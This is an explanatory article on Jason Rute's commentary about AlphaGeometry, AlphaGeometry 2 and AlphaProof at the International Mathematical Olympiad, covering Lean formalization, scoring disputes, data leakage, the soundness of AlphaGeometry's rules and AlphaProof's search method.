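# Jason Rute on AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad

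## Jason Rute, the olympiad and machine-checked proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Since 2019, some AI researchers have also treated it as a goal for AI systems. The main results came in January 2024, with AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems; in July 2024, when AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry's successor together reached a silver-medal score; and in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores. Jason Rute, a mathematical logician who became an AI researcher, commented on these results as they appeared, mostly on the public chat forum for users of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean.

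Rute earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2013 under the logician Jeremy Avigad, with a thesis on algorithmic randomness and computable analysis. Rute's CV then lists a research post at Pennsylvania State University, a few years as a data scientist at CIBO Technologies, and from November 2021 a post at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, building a neural theorem prover for the proof assistant Coq. Rute also contributed to the machine-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, and worked with OpenAI to train a language model on proof steps from Lean's mathematical library. The CV still gave the IBM post in late 2024, and the bibliography *Jason Rute* includes papers from 2025 on Voxtral and Devstral, two models by the French company Mistral AI, so Rute moved to Mistral somewhere in between. Rute also founded the forum's channel on machine learning for theorem proving,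 as a remark in Asher's thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025) confirms. Rute is an expert but not a neutral observer, because Mistral competes with the laboratories under discussion. A recruiting notice that Rute wrote for Mistral offered work on a combined prover and autoformalizer, and the company has since released its own Lean model, *Leanstral 1.5* (2026).

### The contest and its marks

The IMO's *Regulations* (2025) allow each country up to six contestants. On each of two consecutive days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, using only writing and drawing instruments. The participating countries propose the problems, which must be new. A committee draws up a shortlist, and the Jury, made up of the team leaders, picks the six problems from it. The shortlist stays secret until the end of the following year's contest.

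Each solution earns a whole number of points from zero to seven, for a maximum total of 42, so an incomplete argument can earn partial credit. The host country supplies the official markers, called coordinators. A team's leader and deputy read their own students' scripts, and the coordinators read them independently, with both sides using a marking scheme that the Jury approved before the contest. The two sides then meet to agree on a score. If they can't, the dispute goes to the captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury. An outsider who marks a script without the official scheme will probably agree with the coordinators about a complete proof but may well disagree about a partial one.

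The threshold for a gold medal changes each year with the contestants' scores. At most half the contestants normally win a medal, in a ratio of about one gold to two silvers to three bronzes, so roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. In 2024 the threshold was 29 points, which 58 of 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). In 2025 it was 35, which the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, called "a gold medal score" in a statement that Junyan Xu quoted in Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025). The six-point difference matters less to a system that produces either a complete proof or nothing than it does to a student, because the system's scores go up in sevens. Four problems make 28, one point short of the 2024 threshold, and five make 35, which was enough in both years.

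### What Lean checks

A Lean user writes a theorem in a precise formal language and then writes a proof of it. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks that each step follows by the rules of the logic. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in the talk *Lean* that users can export a proof and have it checked independently. Such a proof is called a formal proof. An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, and a person or another model has to judge it. Formal proofs are attractive for AI because nobody needs to trust the author. The kernel accepts even an ugly or roundabout proof if every step is valid.

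The computer can check the proof but not whether the formal statement matches the exam problem, because it is given only the formal statement. A person or an AI model has to translate the problem first (this is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI model does it). If the translation is wrong, the computer can accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

The mistakes are easy to make. In Lean, division by zero gives 0, and so does 3 − 5 if the numbers are natural numbers. A translator who forgets about these "junk values", as Lean's users call them, can turn a hard problem into a trivial or a false one. Joseph Myers chaired the committee that selected the problems for the 2024 olympiad, and had formalized all the non-geometry problems on its shortlist beforehand. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, he warns that the risk of error is high when nobody has tested a statement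 by formalizing a human solution to it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of error in *Discover and Prove*. A 1962 olympiad problem asks for all the numbers x that meet a certain condition, but a widely used formal version required a proof only that every such x lies in a given range. It omitted the other half, that every number in the range meets the condition. Liu and colleagues found and repaired about 15 errors in that collection, miniF2F, and about 20 in another, FIMO, although experts had written both.

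Rute has made the same point about Lean proofs in general. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), Rute recommended "challenge files", which fix the theorem in advance so that a program can confirm that a submitted proof proves it. But Rute noted that the theorem statement "could be misformalized", and a trusted party has to write it. Each additional axiom a proof assumes also makes it harder to believe. In Asher's thread, Rute had already listed autoformalization among tasks "notoriously hard to verify automatically", unlike Lean proofs.

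In a December 2024 post on Bluesky, Rute also called autoformalization the most important need if automatic theorem provers are to solve open problems. Capable general reasoning models already existed, Rute argued, but people couldn't be certain that their output was correct. The technology has advanced a lot since then. The lecture *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude completed the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in some fourteen million lines of verified Lean code. Fermat's theorem is easier than olympiad problems in one respect, because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians have had plenty of time to examine it, while an olympiad brings six new statements every July.

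### One problem in hard mode and easy mode

Problem 1 of the 2024 olympiad shows what a translation involves. Write ⌊x⌋ for x rounded down to an integer. The problem is to find all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n. In Wieser's thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024) the mathematician Floris van Doorn asked whether AlphaProof had received something like this:

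```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋}
    = _ := by
  sorry
```

Eric Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, said yes, apart from some technical precautions about what could go in the blank. The braces stand for the set of real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, n divides the sum of ⌊iα⌋ as i runs from 1 to n. The underscore is the blank for the answer, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

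Trying a few values of α suggests what belongs in the blank. With α = 2, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n. With α = 1 and α = 1/2, this fails at n = 2, where the sums are 3 and 1. So the even integers look like a good guess.

Proving it is a separate task. Let α = 2k + β, where k is an integer and −1 < β ≤ 1. The 2k part adds kn(n + 1), a multiple of n, to the sum, so α has the property exactly when β does.

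- If β = 0, every term is 0 and the property holds.
- If β = 1, it fails at n = 2, as above.
- If β lies strictly between 0 and 1, let m be the first integer with mβ ≥ 1. The terms before the m-th are all 0 and the m-th is 1. The sum is then 1, and since m is at least 2 it does not divide 1.
- If β lies strictly between −1 and 0, let m be the first integer with mβ < −1. The first m − 1 terms are −1 each and the m-th is −2. They add up to −(m + 1), which again is not a multiple of m.

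Only β = 0 survives, so the answer is the even integers.

In easy mode, whoever prepares the problem fills in the answer in advance, here with `{α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}`, and the system only has to prove it. In hard mode, the system also has to find the answer, as the students do. When DeepMind announced the AlphaProof result, the mathematician Heather Macbeth asked in Wieser's thread which mode it had used. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that it was hard mode, adding, "Otherwise I would have been ripping the claim to shreds". Rute remarked in Myers's thread *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025) that some people prefer to call hard mode "standard mode" because the competition normally requires it, and Myers is one of them.

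How much easy mode helps depends on the problem. For Problem 1 it saves a few minutes of trial and error, while on other problems knowing the answer gives a contestant most of the solution. For language models, finding the answer often seems to be the easier part. Liu and colleagues found that the best of them gave the right answer more than 80% of the time on problems where formal provers, working in hard mode, succeeded less than 10% of the time. A system that pairs a language model with a prover may therefore do nearly as well in hard mode as in easy mode, whereas a prover on its own may do much worse.

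Hard mode has a loophole. A system could copy the description on the left of the equals sign into the blank and then prove, in one word, that the set equals itself, and Lean would accept this. Myers therefore wants a human reviewer to confirm that the answer doesn't just restate the question, and sees no general way to automate this check. The solution checker in Compfiles, a public collection of competition problems in Lean, prints the proposed answer for a person to judge. So even when both the problem and the proof are formal, people still have work to do before and after the proof.

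### The Grand Challenge of 2019

The Lean community had set itself a yardstick well before any of these systems existed. On 7 September 2019 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original developer, announced a project to build an AI that could win a gold medal, in de Moura's thread *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019). The rules on the IMO Grand Challenge page, which its organizers labelled a preliminary proposal, were these:

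- The AI receives each problem in Lean and must return a formal proof, which Lean's kernel has to be able to check within ten minutes.
- There is no partial credit.
- The AI has 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, as the students do, but may use any amount of computing power in that time.
- Its makers must release it as open source before the first day of the contest, in a form that others can easily reproduce, and it may not consult the internet.

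The organizers' original reason for the formal-to-formal rule was "to eliminate the need for human judges", as quoted in Commelin's thread *F2F* (2019). The project's page gives a more modest aim, to remove ambiguity about scoring, which is closer to what Lean can deliver given the loophole above. The approach looked laborious at the time. Quanta Magazine (2020) described a team that needed mathematicians to write detailed formal proofs of old olympiad problems and hoped to extract strategies from them for an AI to search through.

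Some important details stayed open. In *Is this happening in 2020?*, Rute (2020) asked whether there would be formal rules, which version of Lean they would require, and whether a system would ever have to "supply a witness", meaning produce the object that a problem asks for. The last question was about hard mode, four years before AlphaProof. In July 2025 a newcomer, Oktai Tatanov, asked in Myers's thread what a winning system would have to do, and Rute replied, "There aren't exactly rules here". Rute added that AlphaProof had set a standard by finding its own answers, and that people would be quick to criticize a system that didn't. Buzzard was firmer, writing in Thaman's thread that the original intent was "absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods".

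No organizer enforces the conditions, so anyone judging a result has to look up who stated the problem and who checked the proof in each case. In 2024 people at DeepMind translated the problems by hand. Myers has argued that all entrants who report formal results should use one shared set of Lean statements, because otherwise nobody can compare the results. In July 2025 Rute publicly asked the teams working in Lean whether they would use Myers's statements, write their own or have a model write them. The checker may have been Lean, the official coordinators, mathematicians whom the laboratory invited, or the laboratory itself.

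Judging a result also requires knowing how much time and computing power the system used, and whether the problems were new to it. The Grand Challenge capped the hours but not the hardware, so "within 4.5 hours" can describe a run on one machine or many thousands. The problems should be new on the morning of the contest because the shortlist is kept secret. Past problems and their solutions have often been online for years, so a model may have been trained on them.

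## AlphaGeometry in 2024: data leakage, soundness and reach

AlphaGeometry, released on 17 January 2024, doesn't use Lean. Lean's library still lacked much of the geometry used in olympiad problems, so Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, adopted a small language made for geometry. It can express that four points lie on a circle or that two lines are parallel, but not an inequality. Excluding problems that are really combinatorics, about 75% of the IMO's geometry problems can be written in it.

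### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

Geometry proofs often need a point that the problem doesn't mention. Take a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and suppose the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the two angles match. A program that only draws conclusions about the given points will never find D, and there are infinitely many points it could add. Earlier programs relied on hand-written rules of thumb for this. Trinh and colleagues trained a language model to do it, on examples that they generated as follows:

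1. A program draws a random diagram, adding one object at a time. It drew nearly a billion of these.
2. A symbolic engine derives every fact it can about the diagram. One half of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y". The other half turns equal angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them. The two halves alternate until nothing new appears.
3. For each derived fact, the program traces back through the deductions to find the premises that the proof used. Some points turn out to be necessary for the proof but not for stating the fact. The program moves these points out of the problem and into the solution.

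This took 100,000 processors 72 hours and produced about 100 million different theorems with proofs, of which 9 million involved at least one extra point. The team trained a small language model with 151 million parameters on all of them, then again on the 9 million.

AlphaGeometry first runs the symbolic engine on a new problem. If the engine stalls, the language model proposes a construction, such as a point X that makes ABCX a parallelogram, and the engine tries again with the larger diagram. The search keeps up to 512 candidate sequences of constructions and runs for up to 16 rounds. The model's suggestions only add points, and the engine makes all the deductions, so a poor suggestion wastes time but doesn't put a false step into the proof.

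AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 items in a test set drawn from past olympiads. The previous best, Wu's method, solved 10. This method, which dates from 1978, turns a geometry statement into polynomial equations in the points' coordinates. In theory it can settle all 30 items, but Trinh and colleagues stopped it after 48 hours on each. *Newclid* (Sicca, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports that Shiven Sinha and colleagues later solved 15 with Wu's method, so the figure of 10 was probably too low.

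The language model contributed less to the 25 solved problems than the headlines suggested. The new symbolic engine solved 14 on its own, and 18 with the old hand-written rules of thumb for adding points. On a larger set of 231 problems, most of them not from the IMO, the gap between the hand-written rules and the language model was narrower, at 92.2% against 98.7%. But the olympiad problems solved only with the language model are the hard ones, which need an unusual construction.

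### Rute's worry about leakage

Rute commented in van Doorn's thread *AlphaGeometry* (2024) about an hour after the news reached the Lean forum, before reading the paper. Rute wrote that the result looked exciting, but added, "Seeing a previous IMO problem could greatly distort the pass rate." All 30 test problems came from olympiads between 2000 and 2022.

Kevin Buzzard replied that, as he understood it, the system had trained on 100 million synthetic problems and no internet data. Junyan Xu agreed that the language model had seen no real olympiad problems, but added that existing problems may have guided the researchers when they designed the method for generating data.

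The paper mostly settles Rute's concern. Trinh and colleagues searched the synthetic data for the test problems and found none. The same search found nearly 20 problems from an older collection of easier geometry, so it could detect matches. Xu's point is harder to dismiss. People who knew what olympiad geometry looks like chose the language, the deduction rules and the list of random constructions, which includes centroids and excentres. I wouldn't call that cheating, since a coach does much the same for students, but it means a score on past problems can overstate how well the system would do on new ones. The only remedy is to test on new problems, and AlphaGeometry's successor was tested on one in July 2024.

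### Recounting the 25

Heather Macbeth, who had read the paper a little early, found the result impressive but put the score at "more like 21/32". Macbeth's objections to the 25 concerned four problems:

- For 2003 Problem 4 and 2004 Problem 5, the translation kept only one direction of an "if and only if".
- 2005 Problem 5 asks for a proof that a certain point exists, and the translation told the system which point it was.
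- 2008 Problem 1 has two parts in the benchmark. The system solved one, and Macbeth objected to counting that as a full problem.

Macbeth also listed five problems that the benchmark left out, although the language could apparently express them. Sicca and colleagues count the benchmark's 30 items as only 27 problems, because some are split into two halves. Adding Macbeth's five gives 32. By that standard, even 21 is slightly high, because it counts both halves of 2002 Problem 2.

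*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepMind paper, gives the first AlphaGeometry a still lower score of 54%. It counts all the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024 as 50 items and credits the system with solving 27. The 50 items include problems that the system couldn't attempt. Whether 54%, 66% or 83% is the right figure depends on whether the question is about all olympiad geometry or only the problems that can be expressed in AlphaGeometry's language.

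Joseph Myers raised a subtler objection about 2002 Problem 2, which asks for a proof that a certain point is the incentre of a triangle. The incentre is where the three internal angle bisectors meet. A triangle also has three excentres, each where one internal bisector meets two external ones. The problem requires a certain angle to be less than 120°, and without this condition the point could be an excentre. Myers recalled that contestants who didn't use the condition to rule out an excentre got at most six points, and argued that no more should be claimed for AlphaGeometry.

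The difficulty arises because the system uses directed angles, which Art of Problem Solving's *Directed angles* defines as the counterclockwise turn from one line to another, ignoring multiples of 180°. If line AB lies at 0° and line AC at 60°, the internal bisector lies at 30°, and the turns from AB to the bisector and from the bisector to AC are both 30°. The external bisector lies at 120°, so the first turn is 120° and the second is −60°, which is the same as 120° when multiples of 180° are ignored. Because the two turns are equal in each case, both lines pass the test for a bisector. Art of Problem Solving warns students not to use directed angles when a problem holds only in a certain configuration, as this one does.

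Trieu Trinh, the paper's first author, joined the thread the next day and accepted the objection. Trinh had translated the problems by hand, and because the deduction rules can't express inequalities, the translated version only required a proof that the point was an incentre or an excentre. Trinh added a similar case, 2004 Problem 1, where the system proved that a point lies on the line BC but not that it lies between B and C. The team had made a claim about marks only for the 2000 and 2015 contests, and had asked an expert to judge those solutions. The coach of the US team recommended full scores on both geometry problems in each year, for a yearly total of 14 points, enough for a bronze medal. Trinh regretted that the press had concentrated on the comparison with human medallists rather than the one with other programs. The objections weaken the comparison with other programs much less,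 because every program got the same translated statements.

### Could the method work elsewhere?

On 22 January Andy Jiang asked in the thread whether similar techniques could work in other parts of mathematics. Rute called this the most important follow-up question. Working mainly from Trinh's explanatory video, Rute put the method's success down to four properties:

1. There is a formal system for checking solutions in the area.
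2. There is an efficient way to generate millions of problems with their solutions.
3. The solutions often contain extra information that helps the proof but isn't needed to state the problem, and a program can find this information and remove it from the statement.
4. A model can learn to predict the missing information.

Rute thought that many areas could fit, perhaps after some work, and pointed to earlier research on symbolic integration, where the extra information is the integral. For example, differentiating x sin x gives sin x + x cos x. The training problem is to integrate sin x + x cos x, and the hidden answer is x sin x. Once a model has guessed the answer, a computer can check it by differentiating.

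Algebraic inequalities are a good test. Pick some expressions at random, say a − b, b − c and c − a. The sum of their squares can't be negative, and after multiplying out and halving, this becomes

a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca.

The squares are the extra information. They don't appear in the inequality, but anyone who has them can finish the proof by multiplying out. A program can produce millions of such examples and check each one, and a model can train to recover the squares, so all four conditions hold. But the generator leaves out some true inequalities. For example, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 ≥ 3x²y² holds for all real x and y, but the difference between its two sides is not a sum of squares of polynomials. A model trained only on the generator's output would have no examples of how to prove it. So the method can start working in an area that meets Rute's conditions, but the conditions don't show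 how much of the area it will cover. Researchers have since built systems of this type for olympiad inequalities, with more varied methods, and Chervonyi and colleagues describe the results as a "great success".

Trinh and colleagues list four ingredients. One of them, a symbolic engine that can complete the proof once it has the extra information, is only implicit in Rute's list. Completing the proof is routine in integration and in the example above, but not in combinatorics. Trinh and colleagues add that formal versions of the basic objects in combinatorics were still at an early stage.

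### Are the rules sound?

A set of rules is sound if it never leads from true statements to a false one. Floris van Doorn suspected within a day that AlphaGeometry's logic was unsound, and others soon gave reasons. Julien Narboux pointed to the rule that the line through the midpoints of AB and AC is parallel to BC, which makes no sense if B and C are the same point. Myers had found that most of the work in formalizing an olympiad geometry problem in Lean went into ruling out such cases, and he saw no sign of that work in AlphaGeometry's proofs. Mirek Olšák, who later worked on AlphaGeometry 2, said the system appeared to rely on a numerical drawing for facts about how points are arranged.

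Sicca and colleagues, who rebuilt the symbolic engine, found that the original program used coordinates to check whether two triangles had the same orientation (clockwise or counterclockwise), but didn't mention the check in the proof. In its proof of 2009 Problem 2, one added point is an intersection of two circles, which generally meet in two points. The program picked one of the two at random, and with the other, two steps of the published proof are false.

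In July 2025 a forum user who has since deleted the account complained in *AlphaGeometry doesn't have a secure foundation* (2025) that the orientation checks had no rigorous basis and that some of the deduction rules were wrong. Rute declined to judge the alleged flaws but asked whether one could "formally verify (or falsify) all the AlphaGeometry rules in Lean" and then translate AlphaGeometry's proofs into Lean automatically. The user was already trying and had found it harder than expected.

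The user's main example was the rule that if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, then the angle between PA and PB equals the angle between QA and QB. We can test it with A at 0°, B at 80° and P at 200° around the circle. The ordinary angle APB is half the arc from A to B, so it is 40°.

- If Q is at 300°, on the same side of AB as P, the angle AQB is also 40°.
- If Q is at 40°, between A and B, the angle AQB is 140°. Opposite angles of a four-sided figure inscribed in a circle add up to 180°, as MIT's *Proofs in Angle Chasing* notes.

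So the rule is false for ordinary angles but holds in both cases for directed angles. A line through two points of the circle at positions s and t has direction (s + t)/2 + 90°. With Q at 40°, QA has direction 110° and QB has direction 150°, a turn of 40°. PA and PB have directions 190° and 230°, again a turn of 40°. In general, the position of P or Q cancels out, so the turn is half the difference between the positions of B and A.

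AlphaGeometry's language uses directed angles, as Chervonyi and colleagues confirm in their table of its terms. Two days after the first post, the user admitted misreading the angle statement but maintained the objection about orientation, which was now the hardest part of the Lean project. On 1 August the user released the rules as a small benchmark for AI provers and reported that many off-the-shelf models failed on it. The discussion tapered off in September without a finished translation.

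The answer to Rute's question therefore seems to be yes for the rules but not yet for the proofs. Some rules did need repair. Newclid's *Rules*, the documentation of the rebuilt engine, lists nine original rules with altered statements and five that the developers replaced for rigour, often to add a missing condition or make a hidden orientation check explicit. But even a correct rule that requires two triangles to have the same orientation can only be used in Lean with a proof that they do, which a drawing doesn't provide.

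### AlphaGeometry 2

AlphaGeometry 2 came from the same team and in effect competed at the 2024 olympiad. Its language also covers moving points and sums of angles or distances, which raised the share of olympiad geometry problems it can express from 66% to 88%. A rewritten engine takes under four seconds to finish a set of computations that used to take almost twenty minutes. The language models are larger, use Google's Gemini architecture and were trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Several searches run in parallel and share the facts they prove.

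Chervonyi and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 benchmark problems, while an average gold medallist would solve an estimated 40.9. Two of the problems it failed, 2018 Problem 6 and 2023 Problem 6, need techniques the engine lacks, such as inversion. Buzzard's reply to Rute no longer applies to the whole system, because some of the language models started from Gemini models that had already been trained on public mathematics data. But those models did no better on their own than models trained from scratch, so leakage probably explains little of the improvement.

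Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad was new, which makes it better evidence than any of the 42. It asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°, a sum the first AlphaGeometry couldn't have expressed. AlphaGeometry 2 added a single point E, chosen so that the angle AEB is a right angle, and this produced the similar triangles the proof needed. Google DeepMind reported that the system solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in its own language. Myers gave the proof seven points, a quarter of the 28 that AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof scored together. According to the AlphaProof paper, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), the problem went to AlphaGeometry 2 because gaps in Lean's library still made many geometry problems impractical to state.

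A year later, in Meiburg's thread *Harmonic* (2025), Myers nevertheless classed that solution as informal because it depends on a diagram for facts about how the points are arranged. The two judgements are compatible, since students' proofs are informal too, and many earn seven points. AlphaGeometry 2 lists its diagram checks as steps in the proof, so a reader can see where the proof relies on the diagram. But each check uses only one drawing, while the theorem covers every triangle that satisfies the conditions, so someone still has to make sure the drawing is typical.

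## AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad: method, time and compute

AlphaProof, working in Lean, attempted every problem of the 2024 olympiad except Problem 4. On 25 July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, finding the answers itself as well as proving them. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaProof made no progress on Problem 5 and failed to solve Problem 3, both in combinatorics. Joseph Myers and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers marked the solutions. AlphaProof's three solutions and AlphaGeometry 2's solution to Problem 4 earned 28 points out of 42, one short of gold.

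According to *alphaproof and the imo*, an essay on the blog Lemmata, Thomas Hubert, one of AlphaProof's leaders, said the team had thought the system might be near an intermediate result on Problem 3 worth the one missing point. They let it run for an extra day, but it made no progress.

### Three days, and people to translate

DeepMind said its systems had solved one problem within minutes and taken up to three days on the others. Three days is 16 times as long as students have for a whole paper of three problems. In Wieser's 2024 thread, Kevin Buzzard asked whether anyone could claim a silver medal after taking three days over a problem, and said the students would also have solved far more with that much time. He then congratulated the team on beating everything that had come before.

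Buzzard was right about the medal. The result also did not meet the 2019 Grand Challenge's conditions on time and open-source release. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), based on a press briefing, reports that one of AlphaProof's three problems took minutes and the others took up to three days. If so, the two systems earned at least 14 of their 28 points within the students' time limit.

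Translating the problems by hand also took time. Problem 1 can be stated in a few lines of Lean, but the Lemmata essay reports that the team needed more than a day to state Problem 5, in which a snail must cross a board of 2024 rows and 2023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Whenever the snail meets a monster, it must start again from the top, but it remembers where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing.

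The answer is three, and most of the proof that three attempts suffice fits in a few lines of prose. The snail first walks along the second row until it meets the monster there. Suppose the monster isn't at either end of the row. The cells below it are all safe, because its column has no other monster. The third row has only one monster, so at least one of the two cells diagonally below the first monster is safe too. The snail tries to go around the monster on one side and, if that fails, on the other. A monster at the end of the row needs a separate argument.

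In Lean, the translator first has to define a strategy, for instance as a function that takes everything the snail has learned and returns its next path. The translator then has to define what it means for a strategy to succeed within a given number of attempts, wherever the monsters are. Myers later wrote complete Lean solutions to both combinatorics problems. The Problem 5 solution was longer than any olympiad solution then in Lean's library or in Compfiles, and the Problem 3 solution was longer still. AlphaProof may therefore have failed at combinatorics as much because these problems are awkward in Lean as because they are hard.

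### Correct but ugly proofs

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large enough n. The only such pair is (1, 1). The key idea is to consider remainders on division by ab + 1, which shares no prime factor with a or b.

1. Euler's theorem gives an exponent k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1.
2. Take a large n that is one less than a multiple of k. Then aⁿ·a leaves remainder 1. So does (−b)·a, because ab leaves remainder −1. Hence aⁿ and −b leave the same remainder, and m divides aⁿ + b. In the same way, m divides bⁿ + a, so m divides g.
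3. Now take a large n that is a multiple of k. Since aⁿ leaves remainder 1 and m divides aⁿ + b, m also divides 1 + b. Likewise it divides 1 + a.
4. So ab + 1 is at most b + 1 and at most a + 1, which forces a = b = 1.

AlphaProof used the same trick but proved the consequence of m dividing g before proving that m does divide g. It also opened with a step that no person would write. Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof begins by induction on the number 12, with the whole argument in the base case and a trivial induction step. The proof of Problem 6, which concerns functions that always satisfy one of two equations, is stranger. People solve this problem by first establishing general properties of such functions. According to the Lemmata essay, AlphaProof's proof establishes no such properties and instead applies the equations repeatedly and works through a very long list of cases.

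Kim Morrison, a mathematician and Lean developer, took the odd syntax as a sign that AlphaProof had learned mostly from interacting with Lean and much less from human proofs. Rute thought existing language models could tidy the style, since rewriting a correct proof is probably much easier than finding one. That would help with Problem 2, but a long list of cases would still not explain the result.

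### Rute's first reading

When Rute commented on 26 July, DeepMind had published only an outline of the method:

1. A version of Gemini, fine-tuned for the task, translates about a million problems from prose into Lean.
2. A second model, the solver, searches for a proof or a disproof of each one.
3. Each proof that Lean accepts becomes training material for the solver, which can then manage harder problems.
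4. During the contest, the same loop runs on variations of the contest problems.

Rute was struck that AlphaProof used "the standard pipeline" of autoformalized problems, search and reinforcement learning. To Rute, the lesson seemed to be that "massive compute and a massive team" can achieve a lot, with the team getting the technical details right. Rute hoped the result would inspire new ideas as well as bigger budgets.

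Half an hour later Rute asked what the system could be doing for three days. He suggested that it might be searching one giant tree of possible proofs, searching many separate trees, or training on a single problem. He also raised the possibility that "AlphaZero", the name of DeepMind's game-playing program, was just branding for quite new ideas, and hoped that it was. The details came only in November 2025, when Hubert and colleagues published *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* in Nature. The paper describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero, so the name wasn't just branding.

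**The search tree.** A user builds a Lean proof out of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the proof state, the list of what remains to be proved. For example, to prove that n² + n is always even, one tactic might split the problem into even n and odd n, leaving two subgoals. In a search tree, each point is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. AlphaZero explores its trees using Monte Carlo tree search, in which a neural network suggests moves and estimates how good each position is. After looking ahead along a branch, the program revises its estimates for the earlier positions and spends more of its time on the branches that look best.

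Rute suggested that the search tree might not be very large, because each step could be slow. An earlier prover, Copra, called GPT-4 at every proof state, and DeepMind had the resources to do something similar for days. Andy Jiang replied that the tree must be enormous, given the length of the proof of Problem 6. Rute conceded the point but assumed that AlphaProof searched for proofs of independent subgoals separately. With 10 plausible tactics at each state, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps, but only 2 × 10¹⁰ to consider if the proof splits at the start into two such subgoals of 10 steps each.

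Rute's assumption about subgoals was correct. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes special points in AlphaProof's tree where a tactic has produced several subgoals and the system picks one to tackle first. Rute was also right that each branch is a whole tactic. Jiang had suggested that the branches were tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces one at a time. Rute's guess about slow steps was probably wrong. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the network 3 billion parameters and the lectures give 30 billion, but either figure would make it far smaller than GPT-4 is thought to be.

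The number of possible tactics is infinite, whereas a chess player has a limited number of legal moves. Rute knew of two ways to handle this. The search can consider only the first few tactics the model proposes, or it can keep sampling new ones as it goes, as an earlier DeepMind method did. He assumed AlphaProof used some form of the second. The lectures describe a network that assigns probabilities to possible tactics, which would fit either method.

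**The value estimate.** Jiang asked how one position in a proof could be better than another, since proving something useless never takes you further from the goal. Rute replied that a bad tactic, such as one that makes the goal false, should lower the value, and that the network's suggestions also guide the search. Rute offered several possibilities for what the value could measure, including the probability that the system can finish the proof from there, the number of steps remaining, and the probability the model assigned to the steps taken so far. Each has drawbacks. Near the end of an easy proof, for instance, the probability of success is near 1 after almost any harmless tactic, so it gives the system little reason to finish. An estimate of the remaining steps still distinguishes a state two steps from the end from one three steps away.

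According to the survey, AlphaProof's network produces both tactics and value estimates. So it learned to evaluate positions, as Rute's first two options require, rather than relying only on the likelihood of the steps so far.

Jiang also wondered how a system could learn from a single problem it hadn't yet solved. Rute pointed out that failed attempts contain information. A tactic that produces an error is a negative signal and a completed subgoal is a positive one, and the same or a similar subgoal may appear in a later attempt. Training can also reduce duplicated effort. The tactics `intro n` and `intro m` differ only in the variable name, so if the search finds that one doesn't lead to a proof, the model can learn not to try the other.

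Kevin Lacker had meanwhile pointed to the line in DeepMind's announcement about training on variations during the contest, and Rute added these as a further source of signals. The variations turned out to be central. For the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof generate millions of variants of each and learn from its attempts to prove or disprove them. A variant of Problem 1 might assume that α is a fraction, or that it lies between 0 and 1. Some variants are easy enough to solve early, and what the network learns from them may carry over to the original. So the system trained on a single problem during those three days, as Rute had suspected, while also running a tree search.

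### What would a copy be for?

On 9 August Nikolai Bobenko asked on the forum whether anyone was building an open-source version of AlphaProof. Rute asked what people would want from one. It could be a machine that solves formalized olympiad problems in three days on a lot of hardware, a way to attack open problems, a basis for research on easier benchmarks, or a practical tool for people who write Lean. Someone halfway through a Lean proof wants help within seconds or minutes, probably on a laptop, so an olympiad solver that needs a data center would be of little use to them. Rute expected researchers to learn a lot from AlphaProof but doubted that practical tools would follow right away. Several open-source provers already resembled it, but most weren't polished enough for ordinary users.

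Morrison agreed that very little was ready for users, and guessed that the big laboratories would skip tools for Lean and go straight to general code generation. Some tools had become available by April 2026, when *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* listed Mistral's open-source Leanstral and a public interface to Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic.

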